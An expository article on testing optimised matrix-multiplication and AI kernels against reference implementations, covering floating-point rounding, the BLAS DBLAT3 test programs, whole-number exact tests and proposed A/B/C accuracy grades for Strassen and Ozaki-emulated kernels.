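# Testing optimised AI kernels against a public reference implementation: what the comparison can certify

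## Kernels, reference implementations and what a comparison can show

In numerical computing, a kernel is a small routine that does one heavy operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a processor or a graphics processor (GPU). Engineers usually check a new, fast kernel by running it on the same inputs as a reference implementation, a simple, openly published program for the same operation, and seeing how far the outputs differ. Writers of linear algebra libraries have worked this way for decades. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026), a study of 2,408 GPU kernels from 41 software repositories, reports that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) software now rely on this method almost entirely.

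A few dozen operations account for nearly all of the computation in a large language model. Matrix multiplication is the main one. Others are attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, normalisation, which rescales a row of numbers to a standard size, and activation functions, which act on one number at a time. Each operation has an exact mathematical definition as a function over the real numbers, and this definition is the kernel's specification. Some standards add rules on formats and rounding.

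### One interface, many implementations

A program can exchange one kernel for another if both have the same interface, meaning the same name, the same list of arguments and the same mathematical meaning. The model case is the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Netlib, the online archive that distributes them, sorts these routines into three levels: vector operations, operations on a matrix and a vector, and operations on two matrices. The central routine of the third level is GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. Its core is the product C = A·B, in which each entry of C is a sum of products:

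C(i, j) = A(i, 1)·B(1, j) + A(i, 2)·B(2, j) + … + A(i, n)·B(n, j)

Three nested loops are enough to multiply two matrices. The reference BLAS is plain Fortran 77 code of this kind, which anyone may download, read and include in a commercial product. According to Netlib, it runs much more slowly than a tuned version on some machines, so hardware vendors and independent developers write their own routines with the same interface.

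Much of the gain comes from using memory efficiently. A processor reads its cache, a small store close to the arithmetic units, far faster than main memory, so a fast GEMM cuts the matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. Kazushige Goto, whose method is taught in a UT Austin course on matrix multiplication, ordered the loops so that a block of A stays in the second-level cache, and wrote the innermost computation in assembly language. Vector instructions add speed by multiplying and adding eight or sixteen pairs of numbers at a time. A kernel that uses them keeps several partial sums and adds those together at the end. Parallel reduction does the same on a larger scale, with many threads each summing a share of the terms, and then combines the subtotals. A fused kernel performs several successive operations in one pass, without storing the results in between.

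Kernels can also run faster by using shorter numbers. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) lists NVIDIA's H100 GPU at 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. According to *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026), many chip makers now build low-precision hardware for matrix multiplication because machine learning needs less precision than most scientific computing.

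Developers rewrite the same operation for each GPU generation, number format, programming language and type of workload. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, each have their own fused kernel for one kind of normalisation, and their developers chose differently between accepting rows of any length and tuning for the lengths they expected. Vu and Tan remark that speed is the only reason to write such a kernel, because a correct slow version already exists. Each optimisation can also introduce a wrong index, offset or boundary.

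### Rounding

Blocking, vector instructions and parallel reduction all change the order in which a kernel adds its terms. The order would not matter in exact arithmetic, but it affects the computed result because the machine rounds after nearly every step.

A floating-point number has the form ±1.f × 2ᵉ, with a fixed number of bits for the fraction f and for the exponent e. Most real numbers fall between two numbers of this form, and the processor normally picks the nearer one. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error of one such rounding. Carson gives the standard model for a single operation on two floating-point numbers x and y:

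computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the result has to stay within the range of the format. Three formats matter most for AI kernels, and *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (2024) lists their properties:

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
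| fp32 | 32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

fp32 is precise to about seven decimal digits and bf16 to between two and three. bf16 has the same exponent range as fp32, which leaves it fewer bits for the fraction than fp16, the other 16-bit format.

Three fp32 numbers are enough to show the effect of order. Take 2²⁴ (which is 16,777,216), 1 and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 1. Just above 2²⁴, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 2 apart. The value 16,777,217 would need 25 significant bits, and it lies exactly halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The usual rule for a tie is to take the neighbour whose last bit is 0, here 16,777,216, so the added 1 vanishes:

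(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. The only rounding in the upper line had a relative error just under 2⁻²⁴, within the unit roundoff, and the subtraction after it was exact. But the final answer is wrong by 100 per cent, because the subtraction cancelled the large part of the number and left only the error.

In bf16 the same thing happens at 256, so a program that adds up a thousand ones, one after another, returns 256. Kernel writers avoid this by adding in a longer format. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) describes the typical normalisation kernel as loading bf16 inputs, doing its sums in fp32 and storing the result in bf16. Shi calls such a set of decisions a precision plan, which lists the places where a correct kernel rounds and the format for each.

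Another source of legitimate difference is the fused multiply-add (FMA), an instruction that computes x·y + z with one rounding, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) gives an fp32 example in which a is 1 + 2⁻²³, the next fp32 number above 1. Its square is 1 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to 1 + 2⁻²² in fp32. A program that rounds the square and then subtracts 1 + 2⁻²² gets 0, while one that uses an FMA gets the exact answer, 2⁻⁴⁶. Both answers conform to IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, and the hardware and compiler settings determine which one a program returns.

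Thread counts matter in the same way. For a sum of four products p₁ to p₄, a simple loop computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while a parallel version computes (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). A CPU program might divide a long sum among 4 threads and a GPU program among blocks of 128, so they group the terms differently. NVIDIA therefore tells programmers that a difference between CPU and GPU results is not automatically evidence of a GPU fault. Shi notes that a kernel writer may choose the order of each sum, its division into tiles and whether to use FMA. A specification and a precision plan together therefore allow a set of correct outputs for one input, and a test that accepts only one of them will reject good kernels.

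### Differential testing and the oracle problem

Differential testing means running two implementations of one specification on the same inputs and treating a disagreement as a sign of a fault. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator produced random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and the test system set aside every program whose results differed. The method saved labour because nobody had to work out the right answer for each of a million test programs, and people looked only at the few that caused a disagreement.

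McKeeman met most of the difficulties that kernel testers face. A disagreement between compilers did not reveal which one was wrong, and most of the faults turned out to be in the compilers used for comparison. Two compilers could also differ and both be right where the C standard left a choice open. McKeeman was not interested in rounding differences, so the test programs printed only a few significant digits of each floating-point number, which amounts to a crude tolerance. Input quality also mattered. Random strings of characters rarely got past a compiler's earliest stage, so McKeeman went through seven levels of generator, ending with programs built around a realistic model, to reach the deeper code.

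Kernel testing faces what software researchers call the oracle problem. An oracle is the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. Anyone can check a program that squares a small number, but nobody knows in advance the product of two random thousand-row matrices. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces one remedy to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed a "pseudo-oracle", a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. A reference implementation is a pseudo-oracle for a kernel and, like any other, cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

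For kernels the oracle also has to allow for rounding. The usual rule passes an output o against a reference value r if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|

where atol is a fixed amount and rtol a fraction of the reference value; together they make up the tolerance. If the tolerance is too small the test raises false alarms, and if it is too large faults get through. Barr and colleagues have words for the two virtues at stake. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Demanding identical bits from a kernel that reorders its sums gives an oracle that is sound, provided the reference is right, and very incomplete. The vocabulary is not uniform, however. Shi uses "sound" for an oracle that rarely rejects a correct kernel, which is close to what Barr and colleagues mean by complete.

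### What "the same function" can mean

An engineer who says a fast kernel computes the same function as its reference may be making any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The strictest standard is bit-exactness, which requires the kernel's output to match the reference in every bit on every input. This is usually impractical for floating-point sums, because the kernel would have to add in the reference's order and lose much of its speed. It is more realistic for quantised kernels, which compute on low-bit numbers with shared scale factors, because they add integers and the order of integer additions does not affect the result. A bit-exact kernel also reproduces the reference's errors. If the reference adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, the kernel must return 0, although the right answer is 1.

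A more flexible claim is that the kernel has bounded error on every input. Here the standard is the exact value of the specification, and the output may miss it by no more than a stated amount. For a sum of n products, s = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, the classical worst-case bound on the computed value ŝ, which Shi quotes, is

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ·(|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|), with γₙ = nu/(1 − nu)

The bound holds for any order of addition, as long as nu is below 1 and no number leaves the format's range. The error it allows grows with the size of the terms, even when the terms cancel. For the three-number example (with each y equal to 1), it allows an error of about 6, so the answers 0 and 1 both satisfy it. So does 5, which no order of adding the three numbers can produce. A faulty kernel can therefore satisfy a valid bound. The condition on nu also limits where the bound applies. Carson points out that it restricts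 low-precision arithmetic to much smaller problems, and for sums in bf16 it fails from 256 terms onward. Demmel and colleagues state a bound of the same form for every entry of a matrix product, replacing the sum of absolute terms with |A|·|B|, the product of the matrices of absolute values.

The weakest claim is that the kernel agrees with the reference on the inputs tested, within some tolerance, and this is all that a differential test observes directly. If the reference is known to lie within some distance of the exact value on one of those inputs, the kernel's error on that input is at most that distance plus the tolerance. The bound does not extend to other inputs. As Vu and Tan write, "a test compares numbers, but correctness is a statement about functions". McKeeman's list of compiler faults includes the Pentium division bug, a hardware fault that gave wrong quotients for rare pairs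 of numbers, with the comment that the tests had not caught it but could have.

Testing every input is feasible for a function of one fp32 number, which has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns, but not for a function of two 2 × 2 fp32 matrices, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible contents, roughly 10⁷⁷. Demmel and colleagues add that a library that passes on one input may later fail on the same input, because it may switch to a different algorithm when the available hardware changes. They would prefer a proof, but a proof needs the source or object code, and vendors often keep both private.

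A certificate for a kernel has to cover inputs that users will supply later and no tester has run. It therefore needs either bit-exactness or bounded error on every input. Agreement on a sample can support it only with further assumptions about how the kernel behaves on other inputs. The BLAS test programs, accuracy grades, conformance suites and proofs of equivalence can be compared by which of these three claims a pass establishes and what assumptions that requires.

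## How the BLAS test programs check a vendor's library

The BLAS came with a model implementation, which anyone could compile, and with test programs for checking other implementations. Dongarra, Du Croz and colleagues published both for the third level, which contains GEMM, in *Algorithm 679* (1990). They intended the model code for machines that had no specialised version or did not need one. Netlib's *The BLAS*, which Jack Dongarra wrote in 1996, describes the BLAS primarily as a specification.

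For DGEMM, the GEMM routine for 64-bit numbers (fp64, with 53 significant bits), the specification fixes a name, thirteen arguments in a set order and the meaning of the result:

C ← α·op(A)·op(B) + β·C

Here α and β are single numbers, and op either leaves a matrix alone or transposes it. The specification also requires each matrix to be stored column by column. An argument called the leading dimension gives the distance between the starts of consecutive columns, which may exceed the number of rows. The implementer chooses the loop order, the blocking, the vector instructions and the number of threads. The specification sets no figure for accuracy, so a vendor who wants one has to look in the test programs. Dongarra concedes that, with hindsight, the specification should perhaps have described the expected accuracy more precisely.

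### A run of DBLAT3

*DBLAT3* (Dongarra, Duff and colleagues, 1989) tests the double-precision Level 3 routines. It still ships with LAPACK, the standard library for linear systems and eigenvalue problems, and in 2023 Martin Koehler added tests for a seventh routine. A user links the program with the library under test and gives it a short data file. The annotated example in the source sets a threshold of 16, matrix sizes of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, α values of 0, 1 and 0.7, and β values of 0, 1 and 1.3. The file then lists the routines, each marked T or F for whether to test it.

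Several of these values are special cases that kernel writers often code separately. A size of 0 leaves nothing to compute, α = 0 makes the product unnecessary, and β = 1 removes a scaling step, while α = 0.7 and β = 1.3 together require the full calculation. For DGEMM, the program tests every combination of six sizes for each of the three matrix dimensions, three transposition settings each for A and B, and three values each of α and β, for a total of 6³ × 3² × 3² = 17,496 calls.

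Before the numerical tests, DBLAT3 tests the error exits by calling each routine with illegal arguments. The routine has to report the position of the bad argument to an error handler named XERBLA. DBLAT3 supplies its own XERBLA, which compares the reported position and routine name with the expected ones.

For each numerical call, the program fills the matrices with pseudo-random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The generator always starts from the same point and has a period of 50, so every run uses the same inputs, built from at most 50 different numbers. The program saves a copy of every argument, calls DGEMM, and checks that nothing except the result has changed.

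The program also checks whether a kernel stays within the rows of each matrix. Where there is room, it makes the leading dimension one larger than the number of rows and fills the spare row below each matrix with a marker value. If a kernel writes one row too far in C, the marker changes and the program reports a fatal error. If a kernel reads one row too far in A or B, its sums include the marker. The program does not detect writes past the last column of C.

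### The test ratio

In the 12,150 calls where neither dimension of C is 0, DBLAT3 passes the result to a subroutine named DMMCH. DMMCH computes the expected answer with its own plain loops, in the same precision as the kernel, and does not call the reference BLAS. DBLAT3 can therefore test the reference BLAS in the same way as any vendor's library.

For each column j, DMMCH computes the expected entries CT and a second array G, which the source calls gauges:

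CT(i) = α·[A(i, 1)·B(1, j) + … + A(i, k)·B(k, j)] + β·C(i, j)

G(i) = |α|·[|A(i, 1)|·|B(1, j)| + … + |A(i, k)|·|B(k, j)|] + |β|·|C(i, j)|

If Ĉ(i, j) is the kernel's output, the test ratio is the largest value, over all entries, of

|CT(i) − Ĉ(i, j)| / (eps · G(i))

Here eps is the spacing of fp64 numbers just above 1, which is 2⁻⁵², or twice the unit roundoff u. The gauge G is the sum of absolute terms from the classical error bound. Where G is 0, the program skips the division.

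A fault in DMMCH would make every test result unreliable, so DBLAT3 tests DMMCH first. It has DMMCH multiply a 32 × 32 matrix of whole numbers by a vector of the numbers 1 to 32. A formula gives the exact answers, the largest of which is 5,984. If DMMCH does not match them all exactly, the program stops with a message that the arithmetic or the compiler may be at fault.

The program tests DTRSM, which solves the triangular system T·X = αB for X, by multiplying T by the kernel's X and measuring how closely the product reproduces αB. It does not compute its own solution to compare with X.

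The program prints "PASSED" for a routine only if the largest ratio over all its calls is below 16. From 16 up to eps^(−1/2), which is 2²⁶ or about 67 million, it prints the ratio and the word "SUSPECT". If any ratio reaches eps^(−1/2), DMMCH reports the result as less than half accurate and the program stops testing the routine. Demmel and colleagues write that the BLAS test code requires only the weak limit of eps^(−1/2). That is the limit for a fatal error, and the limit for "PASSED" is about four million times stricter. A script that searches the output only for fatal errors therefore applies the weak limit.

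A product of one row and one column shows how the two limits work. Let A = (0.3, −0.2), let B have the entries 0.4 and 0.5, and let α = 0.7, β = 1.3 and C = 0.1. Then

CT = 0.7 × (0.12 − 0.10) + 0.13 = 0.144

G = 0.7 × (0.12 + 0.10) + 0.13 = 0.284

| Kernel | Difference from CT | Test ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, last bit differs | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.44 | Passed |
| Stores α in fp32 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 million | Suspect |
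| Reads B in the wrong order | 0.035 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | Fatal |

The two faults in the table are the kinds Netlib expected. In Dongarra's view, indexing errors almost always give a totally wrong result, and using a single-precision variable in a double-precision routine is likely to lose half the precision. The fp32 fault is fatal in other calls. With β = 0 and a single product term, its ratio is 77 million, and the default run includes such calls.

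Dongarra recommends a threshold of 16 from experience and adds that the precise value is not critical. The classical bound explains why 16 works at the default sizes. With at most nine products in a sum, each term goes through at most eleven roundings, so the kernel and DMMCH are each within about 11u·G of the exact value. They differ by at most 22u·G, a ratio of 11, so a correct kernel passes whatever order it adds its products in. The faults in the table have ratios in the millions and above, which leaves a wide range of workable thresholds.

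The threshold does not grow with the length of the sums, so the margin disappears at larger sizes. For sums of 65 products, the longest that DBLAT3 allows, the same calculation gives a ratio of up to 67 between two correct results. Real kernels usually stay far below that because rounding errors partly cancel.

The scheme also depends on the precision of fp64. In bf16, eps is 2⁻⁷, so a threshold of 16 would accept an error of one eighth of the gauge. The fatal limit would be about 11, which is below the threshold for the milder warning. An AI kernel that computes in a short format therefore needs a tolerance derived for that format.

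DMMCH's rounding error has a known bound, so the results of a kernel that passes are also within about 22·eps·G of the exact answer on the 12,150 products the test checks.

### Testing one library against another

DBLAT3 tests one library per run, but it is easy to repeat the run with another. According to *BLAS-TEST(1)*, the Debian manual page for the test programs (Maguire, 2002), the programs load the BLAS at run time, so a user can switch libraries by changing an environment variable. If the reference BLAS passes and the optimised library fails on the same machine, the fault is probably in the optimised library. If both fail, the compiler or the arithmetic may be at fault.

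ATLAS, a library that tunes itself to the machine during installation, makes the comparison directly. Its testing guide names the Netlib programs as the official testers and also describes timing programs that run the same problem through two libraries. By default ATLAS runs against the Fortran reference BLAS, which it compiles for the purpose, on square matrices of sizes 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. If C is the output of the trusted library and D is its own, it computes

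x = ‖C − D‖ / (‖A‖·‖B‖·|α|·eps·max(M, N, K))

where M, N and K are the matrix dimensions and the double bars stand for a matrix norm, one number for the size of a whole matrix. A value above 1 counts as an error. Unlike the ratio in DBLAT3, this one allows for the size of the problem, but a single norm can hide a badly wrong small entry among large ones. The guide calls the check modest. To the question of what can be inferred from an error it answers "Not much", and it recommends running the Netlib testers on both libraries, including the trusted one.

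Developers use the reference differently when testing LAPACK. According to the ATLAS guide, the LAPACK testers always report some failures, whichever BLAS is used. Developers therefore run them on both an optimised and a reference installation and compare the failures. A failure that appears in both may well come from a test that is too strict, while one that appears only with the optimised library needs investigation.

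Other libraries combine the Netlib programs with tests of their own. BLIS, a framework for building BLAS libraries, has its own test suite, configured through two input files, and separate drivers for the BLAS tests. OpenBLAS, a widely used open-source library, includes the Netlib programs in its source code, among them LAPACK's *DBLAT1* (2012), which tests the vector routines. testBLAS's *C++ tester for BLAS*, which is independent of any vendor, runs automatically on the Netlib BLAS, BLIS and OpenBLAS.

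GPU libraries need a reference that runs on the CPU. In rocBLAS, AMD's library, *cblas_interface.cpp* connects the test programs to a CPU library through CBLAS, the C interface to the BLAS, and *unit.hpp* compares two result matrices. The related library hipBLAS follows the same pattern. The CPU functions in its *cblas_interface.h* have names that begin with "ref_" and, according to a comment, serve only for testing. AMD's *Contributor's Guide* requires new unit tests with every new rocBLAS function. Any CPU library with the C interface can serve as the reference, so the reference may itself be a tuned kernel. In that case, a disagreement does not show which side is wrong, as McKeeman found with compilers.

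### Whole-number inputs

The whole-number test that DBLAT3 applies to DMMCH also works on a vendor's kernel. If every entry of A and B is a whole number between −8 and 8, a product of two entries is at most 64 in size, and any sum of up to 1,000 products, in any order, is a whole number at most 64,000 in size. fp32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly, so the kernel never rounds. Blocking, vector instructions, thread counts and fused multiply-adds therefore do not affect the answer, and every correct kernel must match the reference bit for bit. This guarantee holds for sums of up to 262,144 products.

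Floating-point formats have both +0 and −0, and a sum of only −0 terms can come out as either, depending on how the kernel starts the sum. A tester can avoid a mismatch from this by using only non-zero entries, or by comparing values instead of bits.

This test checks that the kernel multiplies and adds the right entries, which Agarwal (2022) called "combinatorial correctness" in *Accuracy of GEMM*, a message to the BLIS developers' mailing list. It catches skipped and repeated terms, transposed indices, wrong leading dimensions, and subtotals that a parallel version loses. If the entries are random non-zero integers from −8 to 8, a wrong entry has a one in 16 chance of holding the same value as the right one. The test therefore misses a fault that misreads ten independent entries about once in a trillion runs.

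The exact comparison on whole numbers detects much smaller errors than a test with a tolerance. For a sum of 1,000 products in fp32, the classical bound allows an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the gauge, while an average term is 10⁻³ of it. A kernel could therefore drop a term smaller than 6 per cent of the average and stay within the bound. With whole numbers, dropping any non-zero term changes the result by at least 1, so the exact comparison detects it.

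The method also works for some shorter formats. A kernel that reads bf16 numbers, adds in fp32 and stores the result in bf16 rounds only once, at the end, so its result must exactly match that of any other kernel with the same precision plan. If the kernel wrongly adds in bf16, which cannot represent every whole number above 256, its larger sums can be wrong and expose the fault.

Whole-number inputs do not test accuracy, because no rounding occurs. A DGEMM that stores α in fp32 passes whenever α is a whole number. Strassen's algorithm, a faster way to multiply matrices with a weaker error bound, also gives exact results as long as its intermediate sums stay small. The method also leaves overflow, underflow and the handling of infinities untested, and it does not extend to exponentials or square roots, which rarely give whole numbers. When Agarwal asked the list how developers check accuracy,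 Paolo Bientinesi, a specialist in linear algebra software, replied that they typically do not consider it for GEMM, because worst-case bounds exist and most implementations trivially satisfy them. Bientinesi named Strassen-like methods and TRSM as exceptions.

### What sizes up to 9 leave unexercised

DBLAT3 mostly tests small matrices, which a blocked library handles differently from large ones. A 9 × 9 matrix of fp64 numbers takes 648 bytes, whereas a block of A in Goto's scheme fills much of the second-level cache and usually has a hundred rows or more. The default run therefore never reaches a second block, so it doesn't test the code that moves from one block to the next and adds the later contributions to C.

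The default run also tests little of a library's vector code. On a processor that handles eight fp64 numbers at a time, sizes 1, 2, 3 and 5 run entirely in the code for leftover elements, and size 9 gives one full vector and one leftover element. Many libraries also use a single thread for small products, and some have a separate routine for them. The default run may therefore never run the parallel code or the main kernel that does nearly all the computation in practice.

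Users can change the sizes in the data file, but only up to 65, the limit compiled into the program. At that size a matrix takes about 33 kilobytes and fits in the second-level cache of a modern processor. The tester for the C interface has similar defaults. Its data file in Debian, *din3*, lists the sizes 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with the same threshold of 16.

DBLAT3 also uses only finite inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The BLAS specification allows a caller to leave C uninitialised when β is 0, and a kernel that multiplies the old contents by 0 anyway returns a "not a number" value (NaN) if the memory contains one. DBLAT3 fills C with finite numbers in every call, so it does not detect this fault.

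The problem sizes in a test can also influence the kernels people submit. Demmel and colleagues describe an open competition to write a fast GPU routine for batched QR decomposition, another matrix operation. Some of the leading entries crashed on problem sizes that the organisers' test code did not include.

Larger test sizes can still miss faults at block boundaries. These faults tend to appear when a dimension is just above or below a multiple of the block size, and ATLAS's default sizes, all multiples of 100, include such dimensions only by chance. Whole-number inputs need no new tolerance at larger sizes, so a tester who knows a library's block sizes can check the dimensions on either side of each one for exact equality. An outside tester of a closed library usually has to guess the block sizes.

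## Accuracy grades for matrix multiplication

DBLAT3 tests every kernel with the same gauge, the sum of absolute terms |A|·|B|, and the same threshold. That suits a GEMM that computes each entry of C as an ordinary sum of products, but some of the fastest kernels now work differently. Strassen-like algorithms save multiplications by combining blocks of the matrices first. Emulated kernels compute fp64 products on the 8-bit integer units that chip makers build for AI. Both satisfy weaker error bounds than an ordinary GEMM, but tests with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 seldom show the difference. In September 2026 Demmel and colleagues proposed grading kernels A, B or C according to the bound they satisfy, and published test code that assigns the grades.

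### The classical bound

The classical bound for a sum of n products, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, comes from counting roundings. Each term is rounded once in the multiplication and at most n − 1 more times in the additions. The computed sum therefore equals the exact sum of slightly altered terms, xₖyₖ(1 + θₖ), where |θₖ| is at most γₙ, or about nu. The order of addition changes only how many times each term is rounded. Numerical analysts call the bound componentwise because the error it allows in one entry of C depends only on the row of A and the column of B that produce it.

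The error can come close to the bound. Demmel and colleagues take x₁y₁ = 1 and make every other product equal to u, which is 2⁻⁵³ in fp64. A loop that adds from left to right first computes 1 + u, an exact tie that rounds to 1, and the same happens at every later step. It returns 1 where the true sum is 1 + (n − 1)u, so its error is (n − 1)u, almost the limit of about nu. If a kernel instead adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, its error grows at most with log₂ n.

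### How faster kernels lose small numbers

Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries may themselves be blocks, so a kernel can repeat the trick inside each block, and the work then grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³. For the top right block of C, Strassen's formulas are

M₃ = A₁₁·(B₁₂ − B₂₂), M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)·B₂₂, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅

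The product A₁₁·B₂₂ is not part of C₁₂. It cancels in exact arithmetic but can leave an error in fp64. For example, with single numbers in place of blocks, let A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 2⁻⁶⁰ and B₂₂ = 1. Then M₃ rounds to −1 and M₅ is 1, so the algorithm returns 0 for C₁₂. The correct value is 2⁻⁶⁰, which an ordinary sum of products computes exactly.

In *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (1970), Brent found that Strassen's method is stable only in a weaker sense than the ordinary method. Webb Miller proved in 1975 that any algorithm satisfying the componentwise bound must do at least n³ operations. Ballard, Benson and colleagues note in *Improving the Numerical Stability of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2015) that a kernel therefore cannot satisfy this bound if it takes even one Strassen-like step before switching to the ordinary method. They also argue that the loss of accuracy is not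 prohibitive in typical use, and that rescaling the matrices first reduces it.

Emulation loses small numbers for another reason, which is that all the entries in a row or column share one scale factor. In the Ozaki I scheme, the kernel scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, writes the entries as fixed-point numbers and cuts them into 8-bit slices. It multiplies slices of A by slices of B on the integer units and adds the partial products in fp64. *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025) notes that the integer format is long enough to make the partial products exact, so rounding enters only when the kernel adds them. The newer Ozaki II scheme turns the entries into whole numbers and works with their remainders after division by several different numbers. It needs fewer matrix products but also uses one scale factor per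 row or column.

The kernel's main weakness is that all entries in a row share one scale. Seven slices hold 55 bits, enough for the 53 significant bits of the row's largest entry. An entry 2⁶⁰ times smaller begins below the last of those bits, so the kernel treats it as 0.

### The three grades

Let Ĉ be the computed product of two n × n matrices, and let u belong to the format in which the kernel stores C. The grades require, for every entry (i, j):

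- **Grade A:** |Ĉ − A·B|(i, j) ≤ f(n)·u·(|A|·|B|)(i, j)
- **Grade B:** |Ĉ − A·B|(i, j) ≤ f(n)·u·(largest size in row i of A)·(largest size in column j of B)
- **Grade C:** |Ĉ − A·B|(i, j) ≤ f(n)·u·(largest size in A)·(largest size in B)

The factor f(n) may differ between grades but may grow no faster than a power of n. The test code requires it to stay below n for an A and below n² for a B. A kernel that earns an A also satisfies the bound for B, and one that earns a B satisfies the bound for C.

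A small example separates them. Let s = 2⁻⁶⁰, let A have the rows (1, s) and (s, s), and let B be the single column (s, 1). The exact results are 2s and s + s², which is almost exactly s. With f(n) = 1 the grades allow these errors:

| Entry of C | Exact value | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2⁻⁵⁹ | 2⁻¹¹² | 2⁻⁵³ | 2⁻⁵³ |
| Second | about 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹¹³ | 2⁻¹¹³ | 2⁻⁵³ |

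Grade B allows an error in the first entry 64 times as large as the answer. A 55-bit emulated kernel returns 0 for this entry, which is within that limit, because it reads the row as (1, 0) and the column as (0, 1). It computes the second entry correctly because both numbers in that row are equally small and share a suitable scale. Under grade C, a kernel may return 0 for both entries.

The calling program could prevent the first failure. If it multiplies the second column of A by 2⁶⁰ and divides the second row of B by 2⁶⁰, the exact product stays the same, but grade B now requires an accurate first entry. Demmel and colleagues call this inner scaling. They also consider outer scaling, which rescales the rows of A and the columns of B and then undoes the change in C. It takes only about n² extra operations and can raise a Strassen kernel from grade C to grade B. Neither kind of scaling changes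 what grade A requires, and several of the tests use this fact.

An ordinary GEMM gets an A regardless of the order of addition. The Ozaki schemes get a B when the number of slices is fixed, and could get an A with enough slices to cover the range of the inputs. A kernel that adds in a longer format than it stores would merit a grade above A. Many AI kernels do this, reading bf16 and adding in fp32, but Demmel and colleagues leave the grading of such mixed formats to future work, and their published results are all for DGEMM.

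The grade a user needs depends on the program that calls the kernel. Grade C is enough for the usual error analysis of LU and QR, two standard matrix factorisations, because that analysis bounds the error relative to the whole matrix. Grade C does not preserve accuracy when the columns of a matrix have very different sizes, as they may when variables have different units. Demmel and colleagues prove that one blocked form of Cholesky, the factorisation for symmetric positive definite matrices, keeps the stronger error bound of the unblocked method if the kernel is graded A or B. With grade C, only the weaker bound holds.

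### Tests that look for zeros

A tester who cannot read a library's code has to find inputs that expose a weaker algorithm. Demmel and colleagues built their tests in sequences, with each version fixing a way to game the previous one, meaning to earn a higher grade than the kernel deserves, on purpose or by accident.

Test 1a fills A and B with random numbers, then sets some rows of A and some columns of B to zero. The matching rows and columns of C must be exactly zero in any ordinary GEMM, whatever arithmetic it uses. A Strassen-like algorithm mixes the zero rows with others and produces exact zeros only if the rounding errors cancel perfectly.

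Vanover (2025), in *Grading the BLAS*, counted the zeros in an experiment of this kind. The correct result contained 2,446,528. BLIS, Netlib, OpenBLAS, cuBLAS and a research version of Ozaki emulation all produced exactly that number, but a Strassen kernel with one level of blocks produced 1,685,659, about 31 per cent fewer. Vanover traced the loss to the two diagonal blocks of C. In the off-diagonal blocks, Strassen adds only blocks that have their zero rows or columns in the same places, so the zeros remain, as in the formulas for C₁₂ above. With a quarter of the rows and columns zero, this kernel can lose at most four sevenths of the zeros, and placing the zero rows and columns at random almost never produces that worst case in a large matrix. A different Strassen variant would lose zeros in different blocks, so Vanover recommends random placement and large matrices for testing an unknown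 library.

A Strassen kernel can exploit outer scaling to pass Test 1a. The scaling code must check for zero rows, which it cannot rescale, and can then write zeros straight into C. Test 1b therefore uses a row of A and a column of B with zeros in complementary positions, such as (a, 0, b, 0) and (0, c, 0, d). Every product in the sum then has a zero factor, although neither the row nor the column is all zeros.

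A kernel can game Test 1b too, by setting every suspiciously small entry of C to zero. An audience member suggested this trick during a talk. *How to grade the accuracy of an implementation of the BLAS*, a set of 2024 slides by Demmel, Li and colleagues, had labelled the test "Not Gamable". Test 1c closes this loophole by making some of the target entries tiny instead of zero. It puts a number x of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ at the same position in the row and the column, so the right answer is x², about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The other non-zero entries in that row and column are about 2⁵⁰⁰ and meet only zeros. A kernel that rescales the row to ordinary size loses x² to underflow, and one that clears small results returns 0 instead of x².

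Demmel and colleagues ran the sequence on 32 × 32 matrices, using kernels whose algorithms they knew. The table gives the number of wrong target values.

| Kernel | Test 1a (of 768) | Test 1b (of 16) | Test 1c (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triple loop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ozaki I and Ozaki II | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Strassen | 524 | 15 | 14 |
| Strassen with outer scaling | 0 | 14 | 15 |
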